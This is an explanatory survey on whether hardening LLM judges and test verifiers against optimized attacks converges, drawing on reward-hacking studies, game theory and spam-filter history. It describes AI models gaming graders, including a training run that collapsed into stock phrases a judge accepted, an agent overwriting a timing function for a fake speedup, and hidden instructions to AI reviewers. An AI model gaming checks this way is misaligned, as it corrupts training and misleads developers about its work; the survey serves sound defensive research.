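# Does hardening AI judges against optimized attacks converge? The contest between evaluators and attackers

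## Judges, attackers and what it would mean for the contest to settle

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often use other programs to grade those systems, since human readers are slow and expensive. When a good grade is valuable, someone will look for answers that score higher than they deserve, and a system can also drift into such answers unintentionally during training. Whoever runs the grader can retrain or patch it against known tricks, but then the search for new ones begins, as it does with spammers and spam filters. Researchers want to know whether this cycle eventually produces graders that are reliably hard to fool, or only replaces old weaknesses with new ones.

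### Graders and where their scores go

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, used to evaluate answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples) and returns an evaluation. The judge returns a score or a verdict such as "correct" for one sample, a preference for two, and a ranking for more than two.

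A verifier does a similar job without a language model. It is a program, typically a set of tests, that decides whether a task is complete. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, study verifiers that grade agents, which are LLMs that can run commands on a computer. They call a verifier hackable if an agent can earn full reward without satisfying the instruction. One example is the verifier in KernelBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that asks for fast code for graphics chips. The verifier checks the code's output and then times the code with a Python clock function. Submitted code can overwrite that function with one that always returns zero, and the verifier then reports an infinite speedup for unoptimised code.

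For open-ended questions, where no test suite exists, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria to check one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives desirable properties positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. The judge marks each property as present or absent, and the answer earns the absolute value of the weight for each desirable property it has and each undesirable one it avoids. Dividing the total earned by the sum of all the absolute values gives a score between 0 and 1. This score can mislead if the judge credits the answer with a criterion it doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters even though every mark is correct, and retraining the judge helps only with the first problem.

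The scores feed into decisions that vary widely in importance. Public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench rely on LLM judges to compare models. In safety tests, a judge decides whether a model's reply to a harmful request counts as harmful. Scientific conferences have started to use LLMs in peer review. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the AI conference AAAI provided fully LLM-generated reviews alongside human ones in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the organisers' own account, reports that participants preferred the LLM reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but also noticed that they misread some equations and tables.

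A wrong grade probably does the most damage in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An error that recurs throughout a training run therefore changes what the model does, while an error on a leaderboard only misplaces the model in the ranking. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the judge receives a question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and returns yes for a reward of 1 or no for a reward of 0.

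### The contestant and the training run

An attacker is a contestant trying to get a better grade from the judge. It may be a company with a model on a leaderboard, an author with a manuscript under review, or an agent told to pass the tests by any means. In the setting described by *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can put anything in its own answer but cannot change the judge's instructions or internal parameters. If the judge compares two answers, the attacker cannot see its rival's. Some attackers see only their scores and try variations by hand, while others know the judge's prompt and scoring rules and use an algorithm to search for higher-scoring answers. Such attempts already occur in practice. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites public manuscripts that contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

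A training run can defeat a judge even when nobody has planned an attack. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when one of their own runs collapsed. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and became stock phrases that announce a solution but never give one. The judge, an LLM called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them. The training procedure cannot distinguish a trick from an improvement when both earn the same reward.

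*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this into a formula. The judge's score J is a sum,

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (a liking for long answers, say) and ε is random noise. Training pushes up J by whatever route is open. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, occurs when the average of B rises as training goes on.

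The two attackers find different weaknesses, so a defence against one may do little about the other. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compares attack strings by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. Some search algorithms produce gibberish with a perplexity between a million and a hundred million, which a model in training would practically never write. The strings that *AdvJudge-Zero* collects score between 1 and 100, and a model could easily produce them by chance. A filter that removes gibberish would therefore stop some contestants but leave a training run as exposed as before.

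### Fixed and adaptive attacks, with an invented example

A fixed attack is one that the attacker prepared before the defence existed and has not changed since. The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of how it works. An attack that was adaptive against one version of a judge therefore becomes a fixed attack when the defender modifies the judge, unless the attacker updates it to account for the change.

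Held-out attacks fall between these. The defender leaves them out of hardening (retraining or patching meant to stop known attacks) and uses them only for testing. They show whether the grader has learned anything beyond the examples used to harden it. But they are a weaker test than an adaptive attack, because nobody has searched for them with the hardened grader as the target.

In this invented example, an LLM judge marks 1,000 answers to mathematics problems, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. It accepts 570 of the right answers, a *legitimate pass rate* of 95%, and 20 of the wrong ones, a *false positive rate* of 5%. An attacker then finds a sentence that sways the judge, adds it to 200 of the wrong answers and gets 120 of them accepted, which is an *attack success rate* of 60%.

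The defender retrains the judge on those 200 answers. When the contestant submits them again, the judge accepts 4, so the fixed attack now succeeds 2% of the time. The contestant then practises against the retrained judge, finds a different sentence and gets 90 of the 200 through, so the adaptive attack succeeds 45% of the time. The judge has also become stricter overall. It accepts 12 of the 400 ordinary wrong answers (3%) but only 528 of the 600 right ones (88%). The defender could truthfully report that the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 2%, but that would leave out that it fell only 15 percentage points once the contestant adapted, and that the acceptance rate for right answers fell 7 points.

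### Three ways the contest could go

A round is one search for attacks followed by one hardening step. The original grader is version 0, and each round produces the next version. Let s(i, j) be the success rate of attacks found against version i when used on version j. Then s(j, j) is the success rate of fresh attacks on version j, and s(i, j) with i < j is the success rate of old attacks replayed on a newer grader.

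If hardening converges, s(j, j) falls toward zero over successive rounds. With the same search effort, attackers find less each round and eventually find nothing.

Hardening may instead help for a few rounds and then stop helping, so that s(j, j) falls and then levels off above zero, perhaps at a twentieth or a third. Such a grader is better than the original and may be good enough for some purposes, but anyone who keeps searching will get through at that rate.

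The worst possibility is a treadmill, in which each new grader resists every old attack but is as easy to fool with a new one as the first grader was. In that case, s(i, j) is close to zero whenever i is smaller than j, but s(j, j) stays about where s(0, 0) was.

Replays of old attacks cannot tell these apart, because s(i, j) falls in all three. Hardening is meant to stop attacks already found, so a low replay rate confirms only that it did so. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider testing against such attacks alone of very limited use. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), which concerns attacks that leak information about training data, explains why: a defence may remove one feature the attacker was using without removing the underlying signal.

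The gap can be very large in practice. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) hardened the verifiers of 102 command-line tasks and attacked them with Claude Opus 5. The success rate of attempts guided by publicly documented exploits fell from 95.4% to 5.2%, but fresh attempts by the same model still succeeded 63.1% of the time when it could read the hardened verifier's source code. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). The defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

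### What to measure, and how the measurements go wrong

s(j, j) distinguishes the three outcomes, so each round needs a new search for attacks. Replaying old attacks is still useful for detecting relapses, because a judge that has just learned to reject one trick may have lost its resistance to another. If old attacks start working again, the contest is cycling.

The legitimate pass rate has to be reported alongside both, because a grader that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues therefore had a "solver" attempt each task honestly after every patch, and kept the patch only if the solver still passed. This check can be too narrow. On KernelBench they used the reference solution instead of a live solver. The reference solution never used one legitimate way of loading code, so the check missed that the patches had blocked it along with the real exploits.

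The measured success rate of fresh attacks, s(j, j), is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests but had not searched hard enough, or not in the right way. A curve that falls to zero may therefore mean that the grader has become strong or that the attacker has failed to find the attacks that work. The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. The Opus 5 attempts succeeded 63.1% of the time with the verifier's source in view, but only 12.1% of the time without source or hints. Comparisons between rounds should hold both the attacker's effort and its knowledge constant.

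Attack success rates also depend on how a study counts success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies report how often a single try succeeds and others how often at least one of many tries does. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries (the number in one study they examine) is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The chance of at least one success can be the right figure for a contestant who can submit many times, and the average per try can be right for a developer who wants to know how often a training reward is wrong.

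Then there is the matter of who decides that an attack succeeded. Often it is another LLM judge, which makes errors of its own. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that this second judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When α is zero, the formula reduces to FPR. A contest that had converged would therefore appear to level off a few points above zero because of the second judge's false positives. Studies of training runs face a similar problem, since they need an estimate of true quality to compare with the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family, and Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three leading models, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders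 agree with one another. Both papers say that their stronger judges are not ground truth.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Researchers can use mathematical models to prove that a contest converges, or that it cannot, given assumptions about what each side sees and does. The proofs don't show whether real judges satisfy those assumptions. The history of spam filtering offers evidence from real attackers with money at stake over a long time, but spammers are contestants, so it offers little evidence about training runs.

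Experiments that harden a judge once and attack it again can show whether its resistance extends beyond the examples used in hardening. But they cover only one round, and the result fits convergence and a plateau equally well. Experiments over many rounds are the most direct evidence on convergence because they show how resistance changes from round to round. Their weakness is that they usually stop when one particular attacker fails. Zhong and colleagues, for example, declare a task "robust against the current hacker" after three failed attempts, which leaves open whether a different attacker would succeed.

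A model can learn to exploit a judge during training without intending to, and only training runs test a judge against this kind of attacker. These runs are expensive, and their results vary by chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, five of ten runs with the same unhardened judge on one mathematics dataset collapsed, so a single healthy run is weak evidence that a judge is robust.

Public benchmarks and deployed AI reviewers provide evidence of evaluators and attackers adapting when both have something to gain, but that evidence is incomplete. Wang and colleagues note that a single study rarely captures a full sequence of move, countermove and further adaptation, and unnoticed attacks go unrecorded. Cost figures help answer a narrower question, which is whether a success rate above zero is tolerable because a successful attack costs more than the grade is worth. These figures need frequent revision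 because the cost of searching for an attack depends on the price of running the models that search.

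## What mathematical models of the contest predict

Researchers have modelled this contest mathematically since at least 2004, usually with a spam filter as the defender. The models give different predictions about whether the contest settles, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how hard it is to alter an answer and how the defender retrains.

### A spam filter and one exchange of replies

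*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can change only the spam. In the experiments, the classifier gained 1 point for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each spam message it let through and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. (The general model also deducts points for measuring a feature, but measuring the words in an email takes almost no effort.) The adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got through, minus W(x, x′), the sum of the penalties for each feature changed in turning the original message x into x′. In the simplest version, the features are words and the penalty is 1 point per added word, so a spammer would add about 20 words at most.

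The filter was naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word contributes

ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

which is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. The filter adds up the contributions and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

The adversary's best reply is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If every word has the same cost, the spammer adds the words that lower the total most, stopping once the message passes. A message 6 points over the threshold would need four words worth −2 each, since three would only bring it to the threshold. When costs differ between words, finding the lowest-cost set is a form of the knapsack problem, which Dalvi and colleagues solved approximately. If that set costs more than the 20 points at stake, the spammer leaves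 the message alone.

The defender can work out this reply too. For each incoming message x′, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after tampering) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the adversary would change into x′.

A message that scores just under the old threshold and contains a few oddly innocent words now looks suspicious, because a spammer would write such a message.

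Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes let through 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the adversary added words, naive Bayes let through all 481, while the improved filter let through 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary instead replaced words with synonyms, the improved filter let through 164 spam messages and naive Bayes let through 408.

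These results cover only one reply from each side. The improved filter is the best response to a spammer who still believes the filter is naive Bayes, so the 93 measures resistance to a fixed attack that the defender had calculated in advance. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the spammer knows the filter's probabilities, which a real spammer would have to learn by sending test messages.

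They did briefly let the game continue, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's classifications in each round. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The innocent words the spammer used most became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate email.

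### Why alternating best replies can cycle

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two sides can fail to settle even when the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing only its own. In this game, the defender multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the answer "good" if the total is positive. The attacker can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. The paper calls a feature non-robust if that amount is at least as large as the feature's average distance from zero, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse what the feature indicates.

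Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for good answers and −0.5 for bad ones, and the attacker can shift it by 1. The attacker in this game tries to cause as many errors as possible, so it alters both kinds of answer. The defender starts with a positive weight on the feature and refits it to the altered answers after each attack.

| Weight in use | Good answers after the attack | Bad answers after the attack | Weight after refitting |
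|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.5 | +0.5 | Negative |
| Negative | +1.5 | −1.5 | Positive |
| Positive | −0.5 | +0.5 | Negative |

The equilibrium attack is a shift of only 0.5, which brings both averages to zero. The feature is then useless to the defender on average, so its best weight is zero, and the attacker gains nothing from changing the shift when the weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to all non-robust features. Alternating replies don't reach this equilibrium because the attacker's best reply to any nonzero weight is the full shift of 1.

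The defender in this example keeps changing but makes no lasting progress. An attack designed for a positive weight backfires against a negative one, so s(0, 1) is low, but s(1, 1) is high. The first attack works again on version 2, so replaying it would reveal the cycle.

Contestants usually control only their own bad answers, which makes reversal a little harder. The averages for good and bad answers are 1 apart, so a shift of 1 only makes them equal, and reversal requires a larger shift. With a shift of 1.5, the bad answers move to +1 while the good ones stay at +0.5, and the weight reverses as before.

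An attacker can easily change an answer's length or formatting, or give it a confident opening. Longer answers are often more complete, so an LLM judge fitted to honest answers may learn to reward length. Attackers then pad their bad answers. After retraining, the judge scores long answers lower, including honest ones, so attackers do better with short ones. At equilibrium, the judge would give length no weight and rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as whether the final number matches the reference answer.

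Ignoring useful features can make a classifier less accurate. Balcan and colleagues built a dataset with one feature that was right 70% of the time and that the attacker couldn't reverse, plus about 2,000 weak features that together identified the class almost perfectly but were easy to shift. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Training against the best possible attack on each candidate set of weights produced one with 70% accuracy in both cases. The equilibrium version of a judge may therefore be robust but not very useful if nearly everything the judge relies on is easy to fake.

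That second method needs a formula for the best attack, which exists for a linear classifier but not for an LLM judge, so a defender would have to search for attacks throughout training. Smaller updates may be a remedy that takes less computation. When Balcan and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training with one small defender step per round did about as well under attack as the second method. Its accuracy under attack fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps per round and almost 20 with three.

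The proof of non-convergence also assumes that the defender refits only to the latest attack. If the defender in the example above refits to all the attacks so far, the good answers average −0.5 under the first attack, +1.5 under the second, and −0.5 under the third and fourth, because the weight stays positive for an extra round. These four values average zero, so the next version ignores the feature, as the equilibrium classifier does. This is a good argument for keeping old attacks in the training set, but an LLM judge has far more than one feature to exploit, and the example doesn't show that a real contest would converge.

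### The condition for retraining to settle

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied a more general problem, in which people react to a predictive model and its owner retrains it on the data that result. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Retraining chooses the θ that minimises average loss (the penalty for errors) on the data produced by the previous model. If two models are a distance d apart, Perdomo and colleagues proved that after retraining they are at most

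(ε × β / γ) × d

apart, where ε is sensitivity, β is smoothness and γ is strong convexity. If εβ/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks every round and retraining converges to one stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. At 0.5, the distance to that model falls below 1% of its starting value in seven rounds. At 0.9 this can take 44. At 1 or above retraining may never converge.

**Sensitivity**, ε, is how much the data change when the model changes by one unit. For a judge, it is how much the submitted answers change after a small retraining step. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could alter three of their ten recorded features at a cost, and ε was the inverse of that cost. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton found a similar effect in their own simulated contest, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, their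 adversary gained 0.19 without changing anything and 0.50 when changes had no cost. When each unit of change took 0.2 off a profit of 1, the best strategy they found gained only 0.20. Rewording an answer to an LLM judge takes very little effort, so sensitivity is probably high.

The attacker's sensitivity to changes in the judge may not be finite. An attacker who always uses the best trick switches as soon as retraining makes another slightly better, so a tiny change to the judge can replace every attack at once. The attacker in Balcan and colleagues' game does this when the weight crosses zero. A model in training changes its answers more gradually, which might keep sensitivity manageable if the defender retrains the judge often.

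**Smoothness** (β) limits how quickly the gradient of the loss (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) can change as the answers or parameters change. A low β would mean that similar answers change the judge's parameters in similar ways during training. That is doubtful for judges that accept an empty answer because it begins with a stock phrase, as the judge did in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run.

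**Strong convexity** means that the loss curves upward in every direction at a rate of at least γ. This guarantees a single best model, which a small shift in the data can move only a little. Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover a fully retrained LLM judge. It could apply if the defender froze the language model and trained only a simple scoring layer on top, with a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty raises γ, but it also limits how much the judge can learn from new attacks. However strong the penalty, sensitivity would have to be below 1, because β can't be smaller than γ.

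A contest that fails the condition may still settle. In the loan simulation, retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivities and diverged at high ones, although the condition strictly held only at the lowest sensitivity, 0.01. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a weaker condition for cases in which some of the data don't react to the model. If that share is always at least α, the condition becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1, so a contest with εβ/γ = 2 would still settle if 60% of the answers came from people who ignored the judge. That might describe a public leaderboard with many honest entrants, though outside changes, such as the arrival of new models, can keep moving the stable point. In a training run, every answer comes from the model being trained, so α is close to zero.

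A stable judge can still be easy to fool. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest loss once people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are close when sensitivity is low relative to strong convexity, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In that example, this happens whenever εβ/γ is above one half, so for values between one half and 1, retraining reliably converges to the worst model. A judge that has stopped changing may therefore still have a high s(j, j).

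The basic theory also assumes that attackers have no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people in the theory react to each model as if it were the first. Real attackers accumulate techniques and gain access to better models, so the same judge may face stronger attacks in later rounds.

### Equilibria with random checks

A defender can also make the rule unpredictable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who doesn't know whether a given participant is an attacker. An attacker receives a reward that depends on its behaviour, minus a fixed penalty if caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for each false alarm. In most cases neither side can settle on a single choice. If the defender used one known rule, the attacker would pick the most rewarding behaviour the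 rule allowed, and if the attacker always behaved the same way, the defender would flag that behaviour.

Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender can do as well by drawing a threshold on the attacker's reward at random as by using any other strategy. With n possible behaviours, this reduces the number of rules to consider from 2ⁿ to n + 1. Where detection is uncertain, the attacker chooses each behaviour in proportion to how often honest participants choose it.

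In this invented example, a fifth of the entrants to a contest are attackers. An entrant can make a small, medium or large claim about its results, worth 2, 4 or 6 to an attacker, and honest entrants make these claims 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An attacker loses 10 if caught, and the defender loses 5 for each false alarm. At equilibrium the defender flags no small claims, 20% of medium ones and 40% of large ones. Every claim is then worth 2 to an attacker on average, since 4 − 0.2 × 10 and 6 − 0.4 × 10 both equal 2. Attackers make small claims 20% of the time, medium ones 60% and large ones 20%, and at those rates the defender gains nothing by flagging more or fewer. The contest has settled because neither side can do better by changing its strategy, but 80% of attacks still succeed and the defender flags 10% of honest entrants.

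The attacker in this model keeps the reward even when caught, as the seller of a malicious app might keep money earned before its removal. Dritsoula and colleagues say this doesn't fit email, since a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. It also doesn't fit a judge that simply rejects an answer. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, dropped this assumption and allowed for attackers whose aims the defender doesn't know, but still found equilibria only in randomised strategies.

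For a judge, the practical equivalent is a random audit that is more likely when the claimed result is more valuable. This should work better on contestants than on a model in training. If a judge accepts a trick 60% of the time and always rejects an ordinary wrong answer, the trick earns an average reward of 0.6, so training still reinforces it. To remove the incentive, the defender would have to subtract at least 1.5 each time the judge caught the trick, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.

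### The finite-evaluation theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is unavoidable whenever an evaluator measures only part of what matters. The first four of their five axioms are that quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluator covers fewer of them (K) than exist (N), the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. The fifth, for agents with several tools, is that each tool adds a dimension of quality and some share of the pairs of tools each add another, because the agent can combine the two tools well or badly.

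The main result needs only the first four axioms, together with an assumption about how the agent weighs its goals. Let wᵢ be the true importance of dimension i and rᵢ the reward that the evaluator gives for it. The agent behaves as if the importance of dimension i were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluator covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent. Every uncovered dimension then loses relative weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into these dimensions than the designer would want, and usually less, and that total quality is always below the best achievable.

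Wang and Huang acknowledge that the core of their model comes from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy. Wang and Huang add an index for each dimension, equal to the agent's effective weight divided by the true weight. Developers could estimate it before deployment because they can inspect the reward model. An index above 1 for length, for example, predicts padded answers.

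The theorem guarantees some loss but not a particular amount. Suppose quality has two equally important dimensions, the evaluator covers one of them at its true value, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. With λ = 0.5, the agent splits it 80–20, and total quality is only about 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is about 23%. Both are reward hacking in Wang and Huang's sense, but a developer might accept the first and not the second.

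The theorem also concerns only the dimensions the evaluator omits, because the evaluator in the model measures all the others correctly. It doesn't rule out training a judge to stop giving answers credit for criteria they don't meet.

The most important assumption here is that coverage, K, stays fixed. The model has a single period, whereas defenders add checks after each round. Some distortion remains as long as K is below N, but the main result allows that distortion to shrink. If N were fixed and every new check covered a new dimension, the defender would eventually cover all N dimensions and the theorem would no longer apply. Wang and Huang accept that this is possible in formal verification, where a program proves that a solution meets its specification, but consider it unrealistic for general AI.

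They use the fifth axiom to argue that checks will cover a shrinking share of the dimensions as agents gain tools. With T tools there are at least T + aT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where a is the share of pairs that interact, so this minimum grows roughly with the square of T. Suppose the minimum is exact and developers write five checks per tool. If every pair interacts, those checks cover 91% of the dimensions at 10 tools, 48% at 20 and 24% at 40. But if only a tenth of pairs interact, five checks per tool cover everything until the agent has more than 81 tools. The argument doesn't apply to a grader of mathematics answers, where the number of tools isn't growing. It also assumes that each check requires a minimum amount of resources that never falls, which is questionable now that developers use AI agents to write checks, as Zhong and colleagues did.

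Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one judge could assess an agent's whole performance without listing the dimensions. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K would be 1. This reply is weak, because the agent in their own model also maximises a single sum. A single score that rose and fell exactly with true quality would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the score reflects every dimension in the right proportion, which the number of scores doesn't determine.

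Coverage could also shrink without any change to the evaluator. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of ability will start to produce work that is harder to assess, and that beyond this point a more capable agent might leave its designer worse off. They offer only a partial argument for this.

A defender can cover more dimensions than any single evaluation measures by varying which ones it checks. If each evaluation checks a random 2 of 10 dimensions, and the agent can't predict which, every dimension carries some expected reward. If the rewards are proportional to each dimension's true importance, the distortion in Wang and Huang's model disappears. But the defender would need to know all ten dimensions in advance and be able to measure each correctly.

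## What the record of spam and spam filters shows

Spammers and the developers of spam filters have been in a contest of this kind, with money at stake, since the 1990s. Its history is unusually easy to study because researchers can still run old filters on old spam. Many tricks became rare after filters began to detect them, but spammers kept finding others. Email still stayed usable, partly because mail providers began to judge the sender as well as the text.

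### From hand-written rules to word counts

The first filters were lists of hand-written rules. Brian Hayes's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007) gives the example of a rule that rejects messages with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line. When a spammer offers "Cheap softwares!!" instead, the rule fails and someone has to write another. In the late 1990s researchers began to build filters that learn from examples which words are typical of spam. The naive Bayes filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game is of this kind. These filters update their word counts whenever the user corrects a mistake.

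Spammers responded by disguising the words that gave them away. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) lists examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and words split up by formatting code that readers don't see. Spammers also added everyday words, or whole passages of Dickens, to outweigh the suspicious ones. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two samples of spam sent to Hotmail users about a year apart, according to a developer's notes on his talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation that maintains the free spam filter SpamAssassin. The average message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. The share of spam with added links to respectable websites rose from zero to 10%.

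Spammers used only a small fraction of the disguises available to them. Hayes cites a calculation that there are 62,424 ways to spell "Viagra" by replacing letters with similar-looking characters. But a search of about 10,000 spam messages found only 113 spellings, and in the 88,324 spam messages that Hayes received over three years, the ordinary spelling was by far the most common. Hayes's filter caught nearly all of the Viagra messages, whatever the spelling. A disguise can even make spam easier to catch, since legitimate messages rarely contain "V1agra". Hayes also describes a review of several experiments, which concluded that adding innocent words to spam probably works only if the spammer can find out which messages got through, and that frequent retraining is an effective defence.

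### Six releases of one filter

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied how spam and filters had changed together. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin on the same 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to early 2010. The messages came from Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive, which he collected at trap addresses that nobody used for real mail. SpamAssassin has several hundred rules, each looking for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or an invalid date. Every rule that matches adds to the message's score, and a total above 5 normally marks it as spam. Guerra and colleagues switched off the rules that need outside information, such as blacklists of senders, because they couldn't always recover what those lists had contained in earlier years.

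| Release | Date | Rules added | Rules removed | Total rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | – | – | 655 |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 283 | 347 | 591 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 187 | 315 | 463 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 159 | 122 | 500 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 367 | 231 | 636 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 92 | 253 | 475 |

Between the first release and the last, developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, so the filter ended with fewer rules than it started with. Each new release dropped between 26% and 53% of the previous release's rules.

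To see how long new rules stayed useful, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the rules introduced in each release matched the average message in each year. The number fell after the release date for every release except the last, 3.3.0, which they suggest was too recent for spammers to have reacted to. It fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others, probably because some old tricks persisted for a long time.

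They then compared the full sets of rules and recorded which release matched the most rules in each message. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had written rules for the spam they had already seen, and spammers then seem to have changed what they sent. In the terms used earlier, 3.2.0 did well against replayed attacks and worse against fresh ones.

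Spammers still used older tricks, though. For spam from 2010, the newest release was best for 60% of messages, 3.2.0 for more than 15%, and each older release for about 10%. (These figures must be approximate, since they add up to more than 100%.) Guerra and colleagues think that some spammers were using outdated software, or still believed that the old tricks worked. The share for 3.2.0 was also rising again in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that 3.3.0 was weak against a tactic from 2006 and returned to that tactic, which would be a real-world case of the cycling that Dalvi and colleagues saw in their repeated game.

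Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The table gives the results for three of the six releases.

| Kind of spam | Share of archive | Caught by 2.4.3 (2002) | Caught by 3.2.0 (2007) | Caught by 3.3.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam, probably with little disguise | 41% | 57% | 98% | 97% |
| Most common from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 100% | 99% |
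| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

When these groups are weighted by size, the 2002 release caught about 30% of the archive, the 2007 release 80% and the 2009 release 87%. That is a large improvement, but the later developers had been able to study most of this spam before writing their rules. Even as the total rose, the share of the oldest group that was caught fell from a third in release 3.2.0 to almost none in 3.3.0. Guerra and colleagues infer that developers concentrated on kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total and neglected the rest. This was a reasonable use of their time while the old tricks were rare, but a spammer who revived one might have got through.

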